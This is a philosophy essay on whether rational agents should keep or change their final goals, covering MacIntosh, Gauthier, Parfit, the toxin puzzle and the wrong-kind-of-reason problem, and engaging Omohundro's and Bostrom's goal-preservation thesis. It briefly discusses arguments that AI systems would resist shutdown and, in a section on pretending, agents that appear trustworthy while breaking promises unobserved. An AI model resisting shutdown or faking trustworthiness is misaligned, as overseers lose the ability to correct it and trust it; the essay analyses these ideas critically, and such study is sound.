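An older debate in the philosophy of practical reason concerns what exactly the requirement to take the means requires. Suppose the diver intends to dive on Saturday and believes that she must book a place on the boat in order to do so. One can state the requirement in two ways:

- Narrow scope: if she intends to dive and believes that she must book, then rationality requires her to intend to book.
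- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if she intends to dive and believes that she must book, she intends to book.

On the narrow-scope reading, if she intends to dive and believes that she must book, she has to intend to book. On the wide-scope reading, she only has to avoid having that intention and belief without intending to book. She can do this by intending to book or by giving up the plan to dive.

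The wide-scope reading is attractive because people can have terrible ends. Raz holds in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality* that a murderer can't create a reason to poison his victim just by adopting the goal of killing him. Likewise, a man can't give himself a reason to drink petrol by resolving to fill his stomach with any liquid he finds. On the narrow-scope reading, rationality nevertheless requires both men to intend the means once they intend the end. On the wide-scope reading, they can meet the requirement by abandoning their ends, which they should do anyway.

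Being coherent is different from doing what one has reason to do, so the narrow-scope reading does not imply that the poisoner has a reason to buy poison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* illustrates the difference with a woman who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes some other liquid for gin. On one theory of reasons, she has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, but if she intends to, her intentions fit her beliefs. A madman who wants a nuclear war and intends to press the button that will start one could be coherent in the same way.

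If the wide-scope reading is right, it seems to help Southan, Ward and Semler, because dropping an end is then one way to do what rationality requires. The usual complaint, called the symmetry objection, is that this reading treats all the ways of complying as equally good. The diver could also comply by ceasing to believe that she needs to book, but doing so because the booking form is tedious would be wishful thinking. Dropping the trip for the same reason seems only a little better. Normally one works out the means from the end, and it is odd to treat giving up the end as an equally good response.

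Defenders of the wide-scope reading can answer that rationality requires more than coherence. The diver should also believe what her evidence supports, which rules out the convenient belief about booking. To rule out convenient changes of plan too, they would need a further requirement not to drop ends without good reason. Even this requirement wouldn't refute Southan and colleagues, who could say that it concerns which ends to have and so belongs to ends-rationality, which the convergence thesis can't rely on.

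But neither reading excuses Marian, who believes that she must press the button if the wall is to be blue. On the narrow-scope reading, she has to intend to press it for as long as she has the goal and the belief. On the wide-scope reading, she may instead drop the goal straight away, but she does neither. From the time she decides against pressing until the goal disappears, she has the goal and the belief without the intention. Ronya is never in this position, because she drops her goal as she decides. The wide-scope reading therefore excuses people who change their minds, but not people who keep an end while arranging to lose it, as the diver does when she books the hypnotist for Thursday.

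Someone might defend Marian by saying that she stops intending a blue wall as soon as she decides not to press. She knows that the wall won't be blue, and it is odd to say that someone intends what she is sure won't happen. On this defence, her case is like Ronya's. But then whatever she loses later isn't an intention, and "goal" must mean something else here, presumably her wanting the wall to be blue.

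### Intending an end and preferring an outcome

Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about. People often drop intentions without being irrational. For example, the diver might intend to catch the 7.40 train, notice that a bus would get her there as quickly, and take the bus instead. She has dropped her intention to catch the train without losing anything she cared about.

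A preference about how the future goes is different. If Marian prefers a blue wall to a half-painted one, the button gives her a choice between them. If she doesn't press it, she chooses the wall she ranks lower and gets nothing to make up for it. By the standard of expected utility, that choice is a mistake when she makes it, whatever she wants the next day.

Omohundro's argument is about goals of this kind. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) also discusses such a goal, in an example where a machine devoted to making paperclips considers whether to care about ecosystems instead. The machine should ask which choice would lead to more paperclips.

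One critic doubted that anything without this connection to outcomes should be called a goal. On this view, if you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report when you have no desire to finish it, you are closer to lying than to having a goal. Southan replied that he needed to say more about this and was writing a paper on it. Another commenter thought of a final goal as something an agent cares about the way Gandhi cares about avoiding murder. Southan replied that the convergence thesis is supposed to cover minds very unlike ours, so "final goal" should include anything an agent pursues for its own sake.

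He wasn't willing to make an exception for people who do care that much. He imagined Ally, who treats everyone's interests exactly like her own, and Egon, who pursues only his own. If somebody said that both should protect their goals, he would want an explanation, and he doubted that he would accept it. But for Ally there is a straightforward instrumental explanation. She wants other people to do well next year, and they will probably do worse if she becomes someone like Egon. This doesn't assume that altruism is morally better than egoism, but it does assume that she wants other people to do well whether or not she still cares about them.

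The disagreement is therefore partly about the word "goal". "The wall is blue" describes the object of Marian's goal, but it doesn't specify whether the goal covers days when she no longer has it. If it does, she has an instrumental reason to keep the goal; otherwise, she can drop it without acting against it. Southan and colleagues are right that the bare idea of a non-instrumental goal doesn't settle this. But intentions usually rest on preferences. Marian presumably intends to paint the wall because she would like it to be blue, and if she still had that preference, it would count against dropping the intention.

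*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) lists the paper with others by Gallow and Sharadin as pushback against the argument that AI systems would resist shutdown because staying on is useful for so many goals. It separately objects that self-preservation might help an agent achieve one goal without serving all its final goals together. The same is true of keeping an end. Suppose Marian also wants to spend the second day with her sick father, and knows that she won't be able to leave the wall alone as long as she wants it blue. The delay objection shows that keeping the goal is a means to a blue wall, but if her father matters more to her, she should let the goal go. Instrumental rationality requires her to choose the option she ranks highest, all things considered, so she has to keep an end only if that option includes keeping it.

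## Cases in which wanting something else gets you what you want

A preference can affect the world other than through what it leads its owner to do, though the argument for keeping one's preferences assumes it can't. MacIntosh (1993), in *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, gives an example. A collector with no marbles wants as many as he can get from a man who has many, and would steal them given the chance. The owner is tired of standing guard, so he offers to hand over 5 marbles if the collector comes to want exactly 5, since someone who wants exactly 5 won't steal more. Otherwise the collector gets none.

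When the collector considers the offer, he still wants as many marbles as possible. Getting 5 marbles satisfies that preference better than getting 0, so he has an instrumental reason to stop wanting as many as possible. The woman was in the same position, because the donor would give her 150 trees only if she had really stopped wanting trees. In both cases, wanting something leaves the person with less of it because someone else reacts to the preference.

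The collector also ends up content, because by the time he has his 5 marbles he wants exactly 5. MacIntosh doesn't rely on this contentment. He thinks the collector should change his preferences even if the owner's condition is that he come to hate marbles.

It may be hard to start wanting exactly 5 marbles on request. MacIntosh believes that a rational person's preferences would shift automatically once he saw the advantage, much as beliefs shift with new evidence. This is doubtful, and the usual test is the toxin puzzle, in which someone is offered a prize for coming to want to drink a mild poison. But the collector could also change his preference indirectly, with a pill, a hypnotist or a new set of friends, in which case he only needs a reason to arrange the change.

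### A test for preferences

MacIntosh concludes from such cases that an agent's set of preferences is rational only if having a different set would not do more to bring about what she now wants, in the order she now ranks it. People already apply this test to means. The diver asks whether running or swimming will do more for her diving, and MacIntosh thinks she should also ask whether wanting something else would do more for it than wanting to dive does.

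The rule gives the same answer as the argument for keeping one's preferences wherever that argument works. In *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, MacIntosh (2001) says that an agent should keep a preference that affects nothing except her own acts, and drop one if dropping it would make its object more likely. If dropping it would make no difference, she may keep it or drop it.

MacIntosh calls values "self-effacing" when keeping them is a mistake by their own standards. One of his examples, taken from the philosopher David Schmidtz, is a man who wants to be attractive to women. Women find men who want this unattractive, so he should drop the wish, and then women will ask him out. He may not care by then, but he will have become attractive, which is what he wanted when he made the decision.

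The rule is demanding, because a person's preferences fail it if any other set would serve them even slightly better, and with so many possible sets, one often will. It also ignores the trouble and expense of changing. A collector who would have to pay a hypnotist more than 5 marbles are worth to him should decline the owner's offer. It seems better to use the rule only to decide when a person has some reason to change, and to weigh the trouble and expense separately.

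### Being someone others can trust

Owners of marbles rarely make such offers, but people do something similar whenever they decide whom to trust. Suppose two divers take each other's equipment home to service it before the next trip, and neither will know until Saturday whether the other has done the work. Servicing a set takes up a dull evening, which costs 1. Having one's own set serviced is worth 3. If neither does any work, each gets 1. The first diver's payoffs are then:

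| | Her partner services her set | Her partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She services his | 3 | 0 |
| She doesn't | 4 | 1 |

Whatever her partner does, she gains 1 by going out for the evening instead, and the same is true for him. So two people who reason this way get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Mintoff (1993) uses in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* to describe Thomas Hobbes's state of nature. There, each person does better to keep the right to use force, whatever the others do, and the result is a war that everybody would rather avoid.

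Gauthier (1986), in *Morals by agreement*, proposed a solution from which he hoped to derive much of morality. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever is best for herself, whereas a constrained maximizer will play her part in an arrangement that benefits everyone, provided she expects to do better that way than if nobody cooperated. Mintoff explains that whether she expects to do better depends on what she thinks the others will do, so she won't knowingly spend an evening working for a cheat.

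Whether an agent benefits from becoming a constrained maximizer depends on how well other people can tell whether she is one. Suppose the diver's partner is already a constrained maximizer, and he judges correctly with probability p whether she is one too. He services her set if he takes her for a cooperator, but not if he takes her for a shirker. She can't tell which he has decided.

If she is a constrained maximizer, she gets 3 when he judges her correctly and 0 when he gets her wrong:

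3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p.

If she is a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 when he sees what she is and 4 when he doesn't:

1p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p.

She can expect more as a cooperator than as a shirker when 6p > 4, that is, when p is above 2/3. If he judges people correctly nine times out of ten, she can expect 2.7 as a cooperator and 1.3 as a shirker. If he is only guessing, so that p is 1/2, she can expect 1.5 as a cooperator and 2.5 as a shirker, and should stay as she is. These figures include only serviced equipment and free evenings, the things she cared about before changing. So even someone who cares only about those things can have a reason to start caring about something else.

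Among strangers she needs better odds. Let r be the share of divers who are constrained maximizers, the rest being shirkers, and let everyone judge everyone else correctly with probability p, independently. A constrained maximizer can then expect 1 + 2p from a partner of her own kind and p from a shirker, while a shirker can expect 4 − 3p and 1. Cooperating pays when

p > (1 + 2r)/(1 + 4r).

If all the others are cooperators, the threshold for p is 0.6. This is a little lower than before because she now misjudges people too, so she sometimes shirks on someone who trusts her. The threshold rises to 0.67 if half the others are cooperators and to 0.78 if a fifth are. If none are, no p is high enough.

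Koons (1994) reports two conditions that Gauthier set. Everyone must be worse off when all are unjust than when all are just, and people must be at least "translucent", meaning that each has a reasonably good chance of recognising what type the others are. With these payoffs, "reasonably good" means above 60%, and well above that where honest people are scarce.

The calculation takes the other divers' characters as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's argument works only in that situation, where one person joins a population of rule-followers who aren't rational actors themselves. If r = 0, so that the club contains only shirkers, nobody gains by being the first to change, even if everyone can read everyone else perfectly. That is a serious problem for Gauthier's larger project, but it matters less here, because the case of a single diver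 joining a mostly honest club is enough to show that an agent can gain by changing its preferences.

The diver may not have changed her preferences, though, since Gauthier speaks of a disposition. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh (1989) finds two accounts of this disposition in Gauthier's book. On the first, it is a mechanism, such as a hypnotic compulsion, that makes her service the equipment while she wishes she were at the cinema. On the second, it is a new preference for cooperating with people who have the same preference. She must then value keeping the agreement at more than 1, since an evening off is worth 1 to her. MacIntosh favours the second account because it makes her cooperation voluntary and rational, given what she now wants.

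Treating the disposition as a new preference also explains why it would last. Suppose her partner returns her equipment on Wednesday and she isn't due to work on his until Friday. By Thursday the disposition has got her everything she adopted it for. If it is a compulsion and she can get rid of it, she should. But if she now wants to keep agreements for their own sake, getting rid of that desire would make her less likely to keep this agreement. The ordinary argument for keeping one's preferences then applies to the preference she has just acquired.

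### Threats

Trust involves coming to want something kind, but an agent can also gain by coming to want something dreadful. Suppose Gandhi wants as few people as possible to be harmed, and a hostile empire will attack unless it expects him to strike back. After an attack, striking back would only add to the harm, so he wouldn't do it. The empire knows that and attacks. If he came to want revenge, and the empire could see it, it might not attack, and then nobody would get hurt.

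This amounts to a murder pill that Gandhi has a reason to take. He refused the original because more people would die if he took it, but fewer might die if he took this one. MacIntosh makes the same point with Christ, who would have to acquire the preferences of Dr. Strangelove, a character MacIntosh describes as a lover of violence on provocation.

In MacIntosh's version, the threat works and prevents all the harm. Real threats sometimes fail, and a vengeful Gandhi would then retaliate. Suppose an attack would kill 100 people, and becoming vengeful would reduce the chance of one from 0.5 to 0.1. If Gandhi stays peaceful, the expected number of deaths is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If he becomes vengeful and his revenge would kill another 100, the expected number is 0.1 × 200 = 20, so by his present standard he should change. But if his revenge would kill 1,000, the expected number is 0.1 × 1,100 = 110,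 and he should stay as he is. The expected deaths are equal when his revenge would kill 400. A vengeful Gandhi would also have no reason to limit his revenge, so the peaceful Gandhi should choose his new preferences carefully.

MacIntosh thinks Gandhi could become the vengeful man and still be Gandhi, though he agrees that such a great difference in values is some evidence that they are two people. In his view, a person is the kind of thing that changes its mind for reasons. If somebody rewired Christ's brain against his will, the result would be a different person, but if Christ reasoned his way to new values because his old ones required it, he would remain himself, just as a scientist remains herself when evidence reverses her opinion. Even if the vengeful man weren't Gandhi, Gandhi could still get what he wants, which is for other people to be safe.

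### Tastes that pay

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, considered which tastes the self-interested person of economic theory would choose. In his model, people's tastes depend on how well those tastes help them commit to doing things that will later look unattractive, such as servicing someone else's equipment when they already have their own back. The resulting tastes are very different from those economists usually assume.

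Frank uses blushing as an example. A blush can give away a lie, which is embarrassing at the time, but being a known blusher is a great advantage where people need to trust one another. A conscience brings its owner this benefit only if others can detect it.

Frank was concerned with one kind of problem. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that in almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting what a player wants, some amount of the distortion gets the player more of what she originally wanted. The distortion could be altruism, spite, overconfidence or a concern for status.

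One of their examples works as follows, with numbers added. Two companies run dive trips from the same harbour. The profit on each of an owner's weekly trips is 14, minus 1 for every trip she runs, minus 0.8 for every trip her rival runs. If both owners care only about money, each runs 5 trips and makes

(14 − 5 − 4) × 5 = 25.

Now suppose that one of them comes to enjoy running trips, and values each one at 1.68 on top of the profit. She will run 6. Her rival expects this and cuts back to an average of 4.6. The enthusiast makes

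(14 − 6 − 3.68) × 6 = 25.92,

which is more than she made when she wanted only money.

Her enthusiasm affects her profit in two ways. It makes her run too many trips, which would have lowered her profit by 1, to 24, if her rival had stayed at 5 trips. But it also leads her rival to cut back, which adds 1.92 to her profit. With a milder enthusiasm, enough to make her run 5.5 trips, the loss would be 0.25 and the gain 0.88. Halving the extra trips removes three quarters of the loss but only about half of the gain.

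The general proof relies on the same fact. For a very small distortion, the change in a player's payoff is

(effect of her own action × change in her action) + (effect of her rival's action × change in his action).

If she was already doing the best she could, a tiny change in her own action has no effect on her payoff, so the first product is zero. The second is almost never exactly zero. It may be negative, in which case she needs the opposite distortion, such as a little spite where a little altruism would hurt her.

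Wherever the theorem applies, a person who wants only the payoff fails MacIntosh's test, because some slightly different set of wants would get her a larger payoff. His rule therefore has the awkward consequence that plain self-interest is almost never rational among people who can see what others want.

The theorem applies only to choices that can vary by small amounts, like the number of trips over a season. The two divers could only service the equipment or not, so a liking for honesty would have made no difference unless it was worth more than 1. The theorem also shows only that a distortion benefits one player when the other has none. In the example, Heifetz and colleagues work out where both sides end up if the more successful preferences spread through inheritance or imitation. With the numbers above, both owners come to value a trip at about 1.81 beyond its profit. Each had a reason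 to acquire this taste, but when both have it, each runs about 5.6 trips and makes about 21.7, which is less than the 25 each made when both cared only about money.

The rival must also know about the enthusiasm, or at least learn to respond to it over many weeks of competition. If he keeps running 5 trips, the enthusiasm only costs her money. Heifetz and colleagues cite several models in which wanting only the payoff is the stable outcome when nobody can observe anyone's preferences. With partial information, the result falls in between. They could not prove a general theorem for that case, but in the example the distortions survive even when each player gets only a noisy signal of what the other wants.

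### Aims that suffer from being pursued

Having a preference can also make it harder to satisfy when no one else is observing the agent. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines Kate, a writer who believes that the best life for her is the happiest one. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also leads her to work until she collapses from exhaustion and becomes depressed for a while. If she cared much less about the books, she would avoid the collapses, but the work would bore her and she would be less happy overall. So if she had started out wanting her own happiness more than anything, she would have had a reason to come to want something else more.

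Parfit calls a theory of what to aim at indirectly self-defeating for a person if trying to achieve its aims would make her achieve them less well. He sets aside people who are merely incompetent, such as a thief who keeps getting caught. Kate, by contrast, would lose out even if she never made a mistake. If she always did what was best for her own happiness, she couldn't care much about her books, and she would be bored.

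The example of Kate depends on happiness being the aim. Someone who thinks that a life goes well when the person's desires are fulfilled could say that Kate is doing fine even when she collapses from overwork, since her books are better for it. Parfit therefore offers another case, in which a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. The only other driver around will take him home for a large reward, payable on arrival. The man can't lie without blushing, and he never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay once he got home, because paying would then be worse for him. The driver can see this too, and leaves him there.

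Parfit argues that the stranded man can't simply decide to keep his promise, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he won't do. The man needs to become trustworthy, and a resolution made by the roadside won't achieve that if he remains the kind of person who breaks such resolutions.

Parfit denies that if it is rational to become the kind of person who pays, it must also be rational to pay. He gives an example he calls "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", after the strategist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The man expects the robber to kill the whole family whether or not he gets the gold, since they could describe his car to the police. So he swallows a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. He says he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. Neither threats nor torture can now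 make him open the safe, and the robber can only flee. Taking the drug was rational, and it would be irrational to take an antidote while the robber is in the house, but what the man does under the drug's influence is still irrational.

The robbery case shows that acts done in a useful state of mind can still be irrational. It doesn't refute MacIntosh's view that the diver acts rationally when she services her partner's equipment on Friday, because the drug leaves the father with no coherent preferences, whereas the diver acts on a new, coherent set. Parfit would reply that servicing the equipment is still irrational on the self-interest theory, which judges an act by whether it is best for her, whatever she now wants. Both think she had reason to change her preferences, but they disagree about which standard applies to her afterwards.

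### New ends as a spur

Schmidtz gave another case in which the benefit comes from the agent's own behaviour. As MacIntosh retells it, a man wants only to stay alive, but pursuing that one goal bores him, and he becomes careless and more likely to be eaten by predators. So he comes to want to raise children, and because they need a living parent, he starts to look after himself. The new desire is a final preference, because he might one day give up his life to save his children, which his wish to survive would never have given him a reason to do. Even so, if wanting to raise children makes him more likely to survive, his wish to survive gave him a reason to acquire that desire.

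MacIntosh objects that the new desire only makes up for the man's irrationality. If the man wants to live more than anything else, he already has all the motivation he needs to be careful, and being careless about what matters most to him is irrational. A fully rational person would not need the children to motivate him. MacIntosh grants, however, that Schmidtz describes rationality well for people as they are.

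This objection means that Schmidtz hasn't shown that a perfectly rational agent could gain by acquiring ends in order to manage itself. But the case still holds for a man who knows he gets bored, since he has to take that into account as he would a bad knee. The objection also doesn't fit Kate very well, because her interest in her books doesn't correct a lapse in her pursuit of happiness. Caring about them makes the work enjoyable, and however rational she was, she could still find it dull to write books she didn't care about.

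### The exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow

Omohundro and Bostrom argued that nearly any advanced agent would protect its goals, but both recognised cases like these. Omohundro noted that an agent might benefit from adding to its utility function a desire for revenge, even when taking revenge would harm the agent, provided its opponent could see the change and believed it. Gandhi is in this position with the empire. Bostrom observed that an agent might miss out on good bargains because nobody trusts it to keep them. It could then adopt honouring its commitments as a final goal and let others check, which is close to what Gauthier recommended.

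Bostrom also mentioned that other people may simply care what an agent wants. A father might be happier if his daughter came to love the family business. If she wants him to be happy, this gives her some reason to try to love it, even if she isn't bargaining with him or trying to win his trust.

Two other exceptions don't involve other people. First, a machine whose utility function takes up a lot of storage could free space by deleting the parts that cover situations it will almost certainly never meet. Second, an agent may have preferences about its own preferences. Bostrom's example is an agent that wants to become compassionate. Omohundro's stranger example is a machine that gets utility only while its utility function is set to zero. It has to erase its own goal to get any utility, and then it has no reason to do anything.

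Omohundro thought such circumstances would be rare, which may be right for a machine working alone. But the theorem of Heifetz and colleagues suggests that when agents can observe one another's preferences, the exception for others' reactions applies to most of their interactions.

### Why not just pretend?

The collector could tell the owner that he now wants exactly 5 marbles, take the 5, and steal more next week. If the reward depends on what another person believes about one's preferences, it seems better to create that belief without changing the preferences. Parfit raises this objection to the claim that self-interested people should make themselves trustworthy. A man who only seems trustworthy benefits from agreements with other people and can still break a promise whenever no one will find out.

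The calculation for the two divers already covers pretending, because the pretender is the straightforward maximizer, who gets 4 when his partner misjudges him and 1 when she doesn't. Pretending is therefore better when p is below 2/3, and a real change is better when p is above it. So a gifted liar has little reason to become honest, but the man in the desert has a strong reason to, because he blushes. Parfit thinks many people can't lie convincingly, and that cheap, accurate lie detectors would leave more of us unable to.

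Pretending has its own drawbacks. The pretender must keep track of who is looking and act as if he had the preference whenever someone might be, which may mean keeping most of his promises anyway. In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) extended their analysis to people who can misrepresent what they want at some loss to themselves, and to people whose preferences are visible in some encounters and hidden in others. In the example of the two companies, distorted preferences survive in both settings.

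Mimics still threaten the evolutionary argument. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes how a population whose members act against their own interests can be displaced by newcomers who copy its behaviour towards everyone else but do something more profitable with each other. It also points out that this strategy may take more effort to learn and carry out than acting on one's preferences. If so, being honest could take less effort than imitating honesty well.

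Even when pretending would fool nobody, the agent may have an alternative to changing what she wants. The stranded man could sign over his watch. The owner of the dive boats could hire a manager who loves running trips, and Heifetz and colleagues point out that their theorem also applies to hired delegates. An agent has an instrumental reason to change her preferences only if doing so is better than these alternatives, which often have fewer drawbacks and are easier to undo.

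Pretending fails when the benefit doesn't come from what other people believe. Kate can tell her publisher that she cares about her books, but saying so won't make the work less boring. If the neighbours think Schmidtz's bachelor wants a family, that won't make him any better at watching out for predators. The robber's victim does need to convince someone, but if he only acted mad instead of taking the drug, he would probably open the safe when the robber tortured him to see whether he would give in.

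## Reasons to prefer something and reasons to make oneself prefer it

The collector will get his 5 marbles if he comes to want exactly 5. That gives him a reason, but it is not obvious whether it is a reason to want exactly 5 marbles or only a reason to visit a hypnotist who would make him want exactly 5. On the second view, acquiring a preference can be instrumentally rational, but the preference itself can't be.

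### A million dollars for an intention

Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) describes an offer that separates these two kinds of reasons. An eccentric billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which you are certain is accurate, will detect whether you have the intention. You don't have to drink the toxin, and you are free to change your mind once you've been paid.

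You can't win the million by planning to collect it and then pour the toxin away, because if that is your plan at midnight, you don't intend to drink the toxin. Nor can you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, because someone who plans to drop an intention doesn't really have it; at most, Kavka remarks, they intend to intend.

Your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests giving yourself a separate incentive to drink the toxin, such as signing an agreement to donate everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't. Your daughter, a lawyer, finds that the billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, as well as hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention or making yourself forget the awkward facts. As midnight approaches, you grit your teeth and keep muttering "I will drink that toxin."

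Suppose a day's illness is as bad for you as losing $1,000. If the billionaire paid you the million for drinking the toxin, you would come out $999,000 ahead, so you would drink it despite the illness. But he pays for the intention, so by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the million or not, and drinking will leave you the equivalent of $1,000 worse off in both cases. You know tonight that you will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to.

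Kavka concludes that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than an inner command that you could give yourself at the right moment. Those reasons have to come from the act or its consequences. The prize is a consequence of intending to drink, not of drinking, so it can't support the intention in the usual way. He compares intention with belief. If someone offered the diver a million dollars to believe that her air tank was full, she still couldn't believe it while looking at a gauge that showed it half empty.

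The toxin puzzle is about intentions, and preferences might be different. People often want to do things they don't intend to do, so knowing that you won't drink the toxin needn't stop you from wanting to. MacIntosh retells the story with a prize for wanting to drink. The obstacle in this version is that the prize doesn't make a day of nausea any more attractive.

### Object-given and state-given reasons

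Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, distinguishes two sources of reasons for a desire. An object-given reason comes from facts about what one wants, whereas a state-given reason comes from facts about one's wanting it. The million dollars is a state-given reason. Both kinds can concern either what is good in itself or what has good effects, and Parfit thinks you might have all four reasons for a single desire, such as wanting a friend's suffering to end:

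| | Good in itself | Good effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | The end of her suffering | She can enjoy life again |
| State-given | Your wanting it to end | Your sympathy comforts her |

Parfit argues that if all reasons come from desires, the top left-hand box must be empty. A reason to want her suffering to end for its own sake would have to come from some desire. It can't come from the desire for her suffering to end, because wanting something doesn't give you a reason to want it. If it came from another desire, it would be a reason to want her suffering to end as a means to something else, or because wanting it to end has benefits.

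Parfit believes that some things are worth wanting whatever anyone wants, so he can accept object-given reasons for final preferences. An instrumentalist can't, because she thinks that all reasons come from what the agent already wants. For her, any reason to have a final preference has to be state-given. If state-given reasons aren't reasons for preferences, her view leaves no reason for any final preference, however sensible it seems.

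### The demon and the saucer of mud

Roger Crisp imagined a demon who will cause someone severe pain unless he prefers a certain saucer of mud. In *The Strike of the Demon*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004) use the example to test a well-known definition of value, which they trace to Franz Brentano in 1889. It says that a thing is valuable if it is fitting to favour it, meaning that there are reasons to want, admire or cherish it. A wilderness is valuable, for instance, because its unspoiled state is a reason to cherish it. But the demon's threat seems to be an excellent reason to want the saucer of mud, even though the mud remains worthless. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason problem.

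Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue against the idea that the mud has become valuable as a way of avoiding pain. People can want things that don't exist, so the victim may not need the mud to want it. If there were no mud, he wouldn't be in trouble. And the demon could insist that he want it for its own sake.

The problem also arises without demons. Suppose Parfit's writer, Kate, thinks only happiness is valuable for its own sake. Wanting her books to be good for their own sake makes her happier, so she has a reason to want this, even though she thinks good books have no such value. Similar reasons can count against an attitude. The philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson describe a rich, generous but touchy friend who will share less if he suspects you of envying him. That is a good reason not to envy him, but it doesn't make his possessions less enviable.

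Parfit's distinction suggests a simple repair, which is to count only object-given reasons when deciding what is valuable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that this repair doesn't work, because every fact about an attitude has a matching fact about its object. If wanting the mud would spare you pain, the mud has the property of being such that wanting it would spare you pain. Since this property looks rather artificial, they also change the example so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His readiness to punish people who don't admire him is a real feature of him, but it doesn't make him admirable.

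*The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* argues that the repair also can't account for some good reasons against intending or believing something. For example, if the weather forecast comes out on Friday, the diver has a good reason on Wednesday not to decide yet about Saturday's dive. This is a reason against deciding too early, not against the dive.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen prefer another test, on which a reason of the right kind both justifies the attitude and is what one favours the thing for. When we admire a woman for her courage, her courage both justifies our admiration and is what we admire in her. The reason for wanting the mud fails this test. You might try to want the mud for its colour or texture, but wanting it because wanting it will save you from pain isn't wanting it for its own sake.

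The philosopher Folke Tersman then thought of a demon who demands admiration for his determination to punish anyone who doesn't admire him for it. That determination is now both the reason to admire him and what he is to be admired for, but it still isn't admirable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen considered further repairs and ended unsure whether the problem could be solved.

### Is the threat a reason to want the mud?

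The demon's threat is a problem for the definition of value only if it is a reason to want the mud. Parfit denies that it is. He imagines knowing that he will be tortured tomorrow. He might be better off wanting this, since he could then look forward to it happily, but he thinks wanting torture for its own sake would still be irrational. The benefit gives him a reason to want to have the desire, and to cause himself to have it if he can. The philosopher Allan Gibbard similarly describes a courtier of Cleopatra's who has every reason to be angry about an unjust execution, but also a reason to want not to be angry, because his anger could bring him serious harm. John Skorupski takes the same view.

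Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that Parfit and Gibbard rely only on their intuitions. If the good effects of an act are reasons to do it, they see no reason why the good effects of an attitude wouldn't be reasons to have it. They also argue that, since the demon rewards people for wanting the mud and not for trying to want it, a person has a reason to try only because he already has a reason to want it. Finally, they mention D'Arms and Jacobson's complaint that if the courtier felt everything Gibbard thinks he has reason to feel, he would be dangerously angry while vainly wishing that he weren't.

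The comparison with acts may not work, though, because a state can be useful to someone without her having any reason to be in it. A slow heartbeat helps the diver save air. This gives her a reason to breathe calmly, which will slow her heart, but her heart doesn't beat for reasons. Wanting isn't an act like going for a run, but unlike a heartbeat it responds to some considerations. She may stop wanting to visit a reef when she hears that the coral is dead. The dispute is largely about whether wanting something can respond in the same way to the benefits of wanting it.

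Cosker Rowland (2017), in *Reasons or Fittingness First*, discusses Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way's condition that a fact is a reason for a response only if it is the sort of thing we could base that response on. You could telephone a hypnotist because of the billionaire's prize, so the condition allows the prize to be a reason to telephone. But if you couldn't intend to drink the toxin because of the prize, then on this condition the prize isn't a reason to intend to drink it.

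Persson, replying to Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, also looks at what people can reach by reasoning. He thinks a reason is a reason for whatever response it directly justifies as the outcome of reasoning. Someone who reflects that wanting the mud would save him from pain can reason his way to trying to want it. He could presumably reason his way to wanting the mud itself only if he found something about it worth wanting.

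Way (2012), in *Transmission and the Wrong Kind of Reason*, argues from how one reason gives rise to others. The diver's reasons for wanting to be at the reef are also reasons for wanting a place on the boat. Way observes that reasons like the demon's threat give rise to others very differently. In the toxin case, if the prize were an ordinary reason to intend to drink, it should also be a reason to intend whatever drinking requires, such as getting the stopper out of the vial. But the billionaire doesn't care whether you can get the stopper out. His prize gives you a reason to do things that would help you form the intention, such as seeing a hypnotist. We would expect this if the prize were a reason to bring about the intention, and it is better evidence for the sceptics than Parfit's example of torture, which persuades only people who already share his intuition.

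### Piller's two apples

Piller (2006), in *Kinds of Practical Reasons*, defends the other side. He distinguishes content-related reasons, which can be described without mentioning the attitude they support, from attitude-related reasons, which can't. If he wants to eat an apple because eating one is healthy, his reason is content-related, but if he wants to eat one because he wants to be someone who wants apples, it is attitude-related.

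He borrows a story from the economist Amartya Sen, in which two boys find a large apple and a small one. The first boy invites the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first complains that this was unfair. The second asks which apple he would have chosen, and the first says the small one. The second replies that the first has no grounds for complaint, since that's the one he got.

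Piller thinks the first boy is consistent. When it is his turn to choose, he prefers the small apple because preferring it is polite. When someone else chooses for him, politeness is irrelevant and he would like the large one. So the politeness of the preference is a reason for having it. Piller concludes that we should prefer whatever it is best to prefer, which is not always what is best. But other reasons can outweigh the benefits of having a preference. If the small apple carried a chemical that the boy was allergic to, his reason to avoid it would be stronger than his reason to be polite.

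However, the story has a simpler explanation. The boy may prefer the large apple throughout and take the small one to be polite, since politeness often means not acting on one's preferences. In that case, politeness is a reason for him to take the small apple, but the story doesn't show that it is a reason for him to prefer it.

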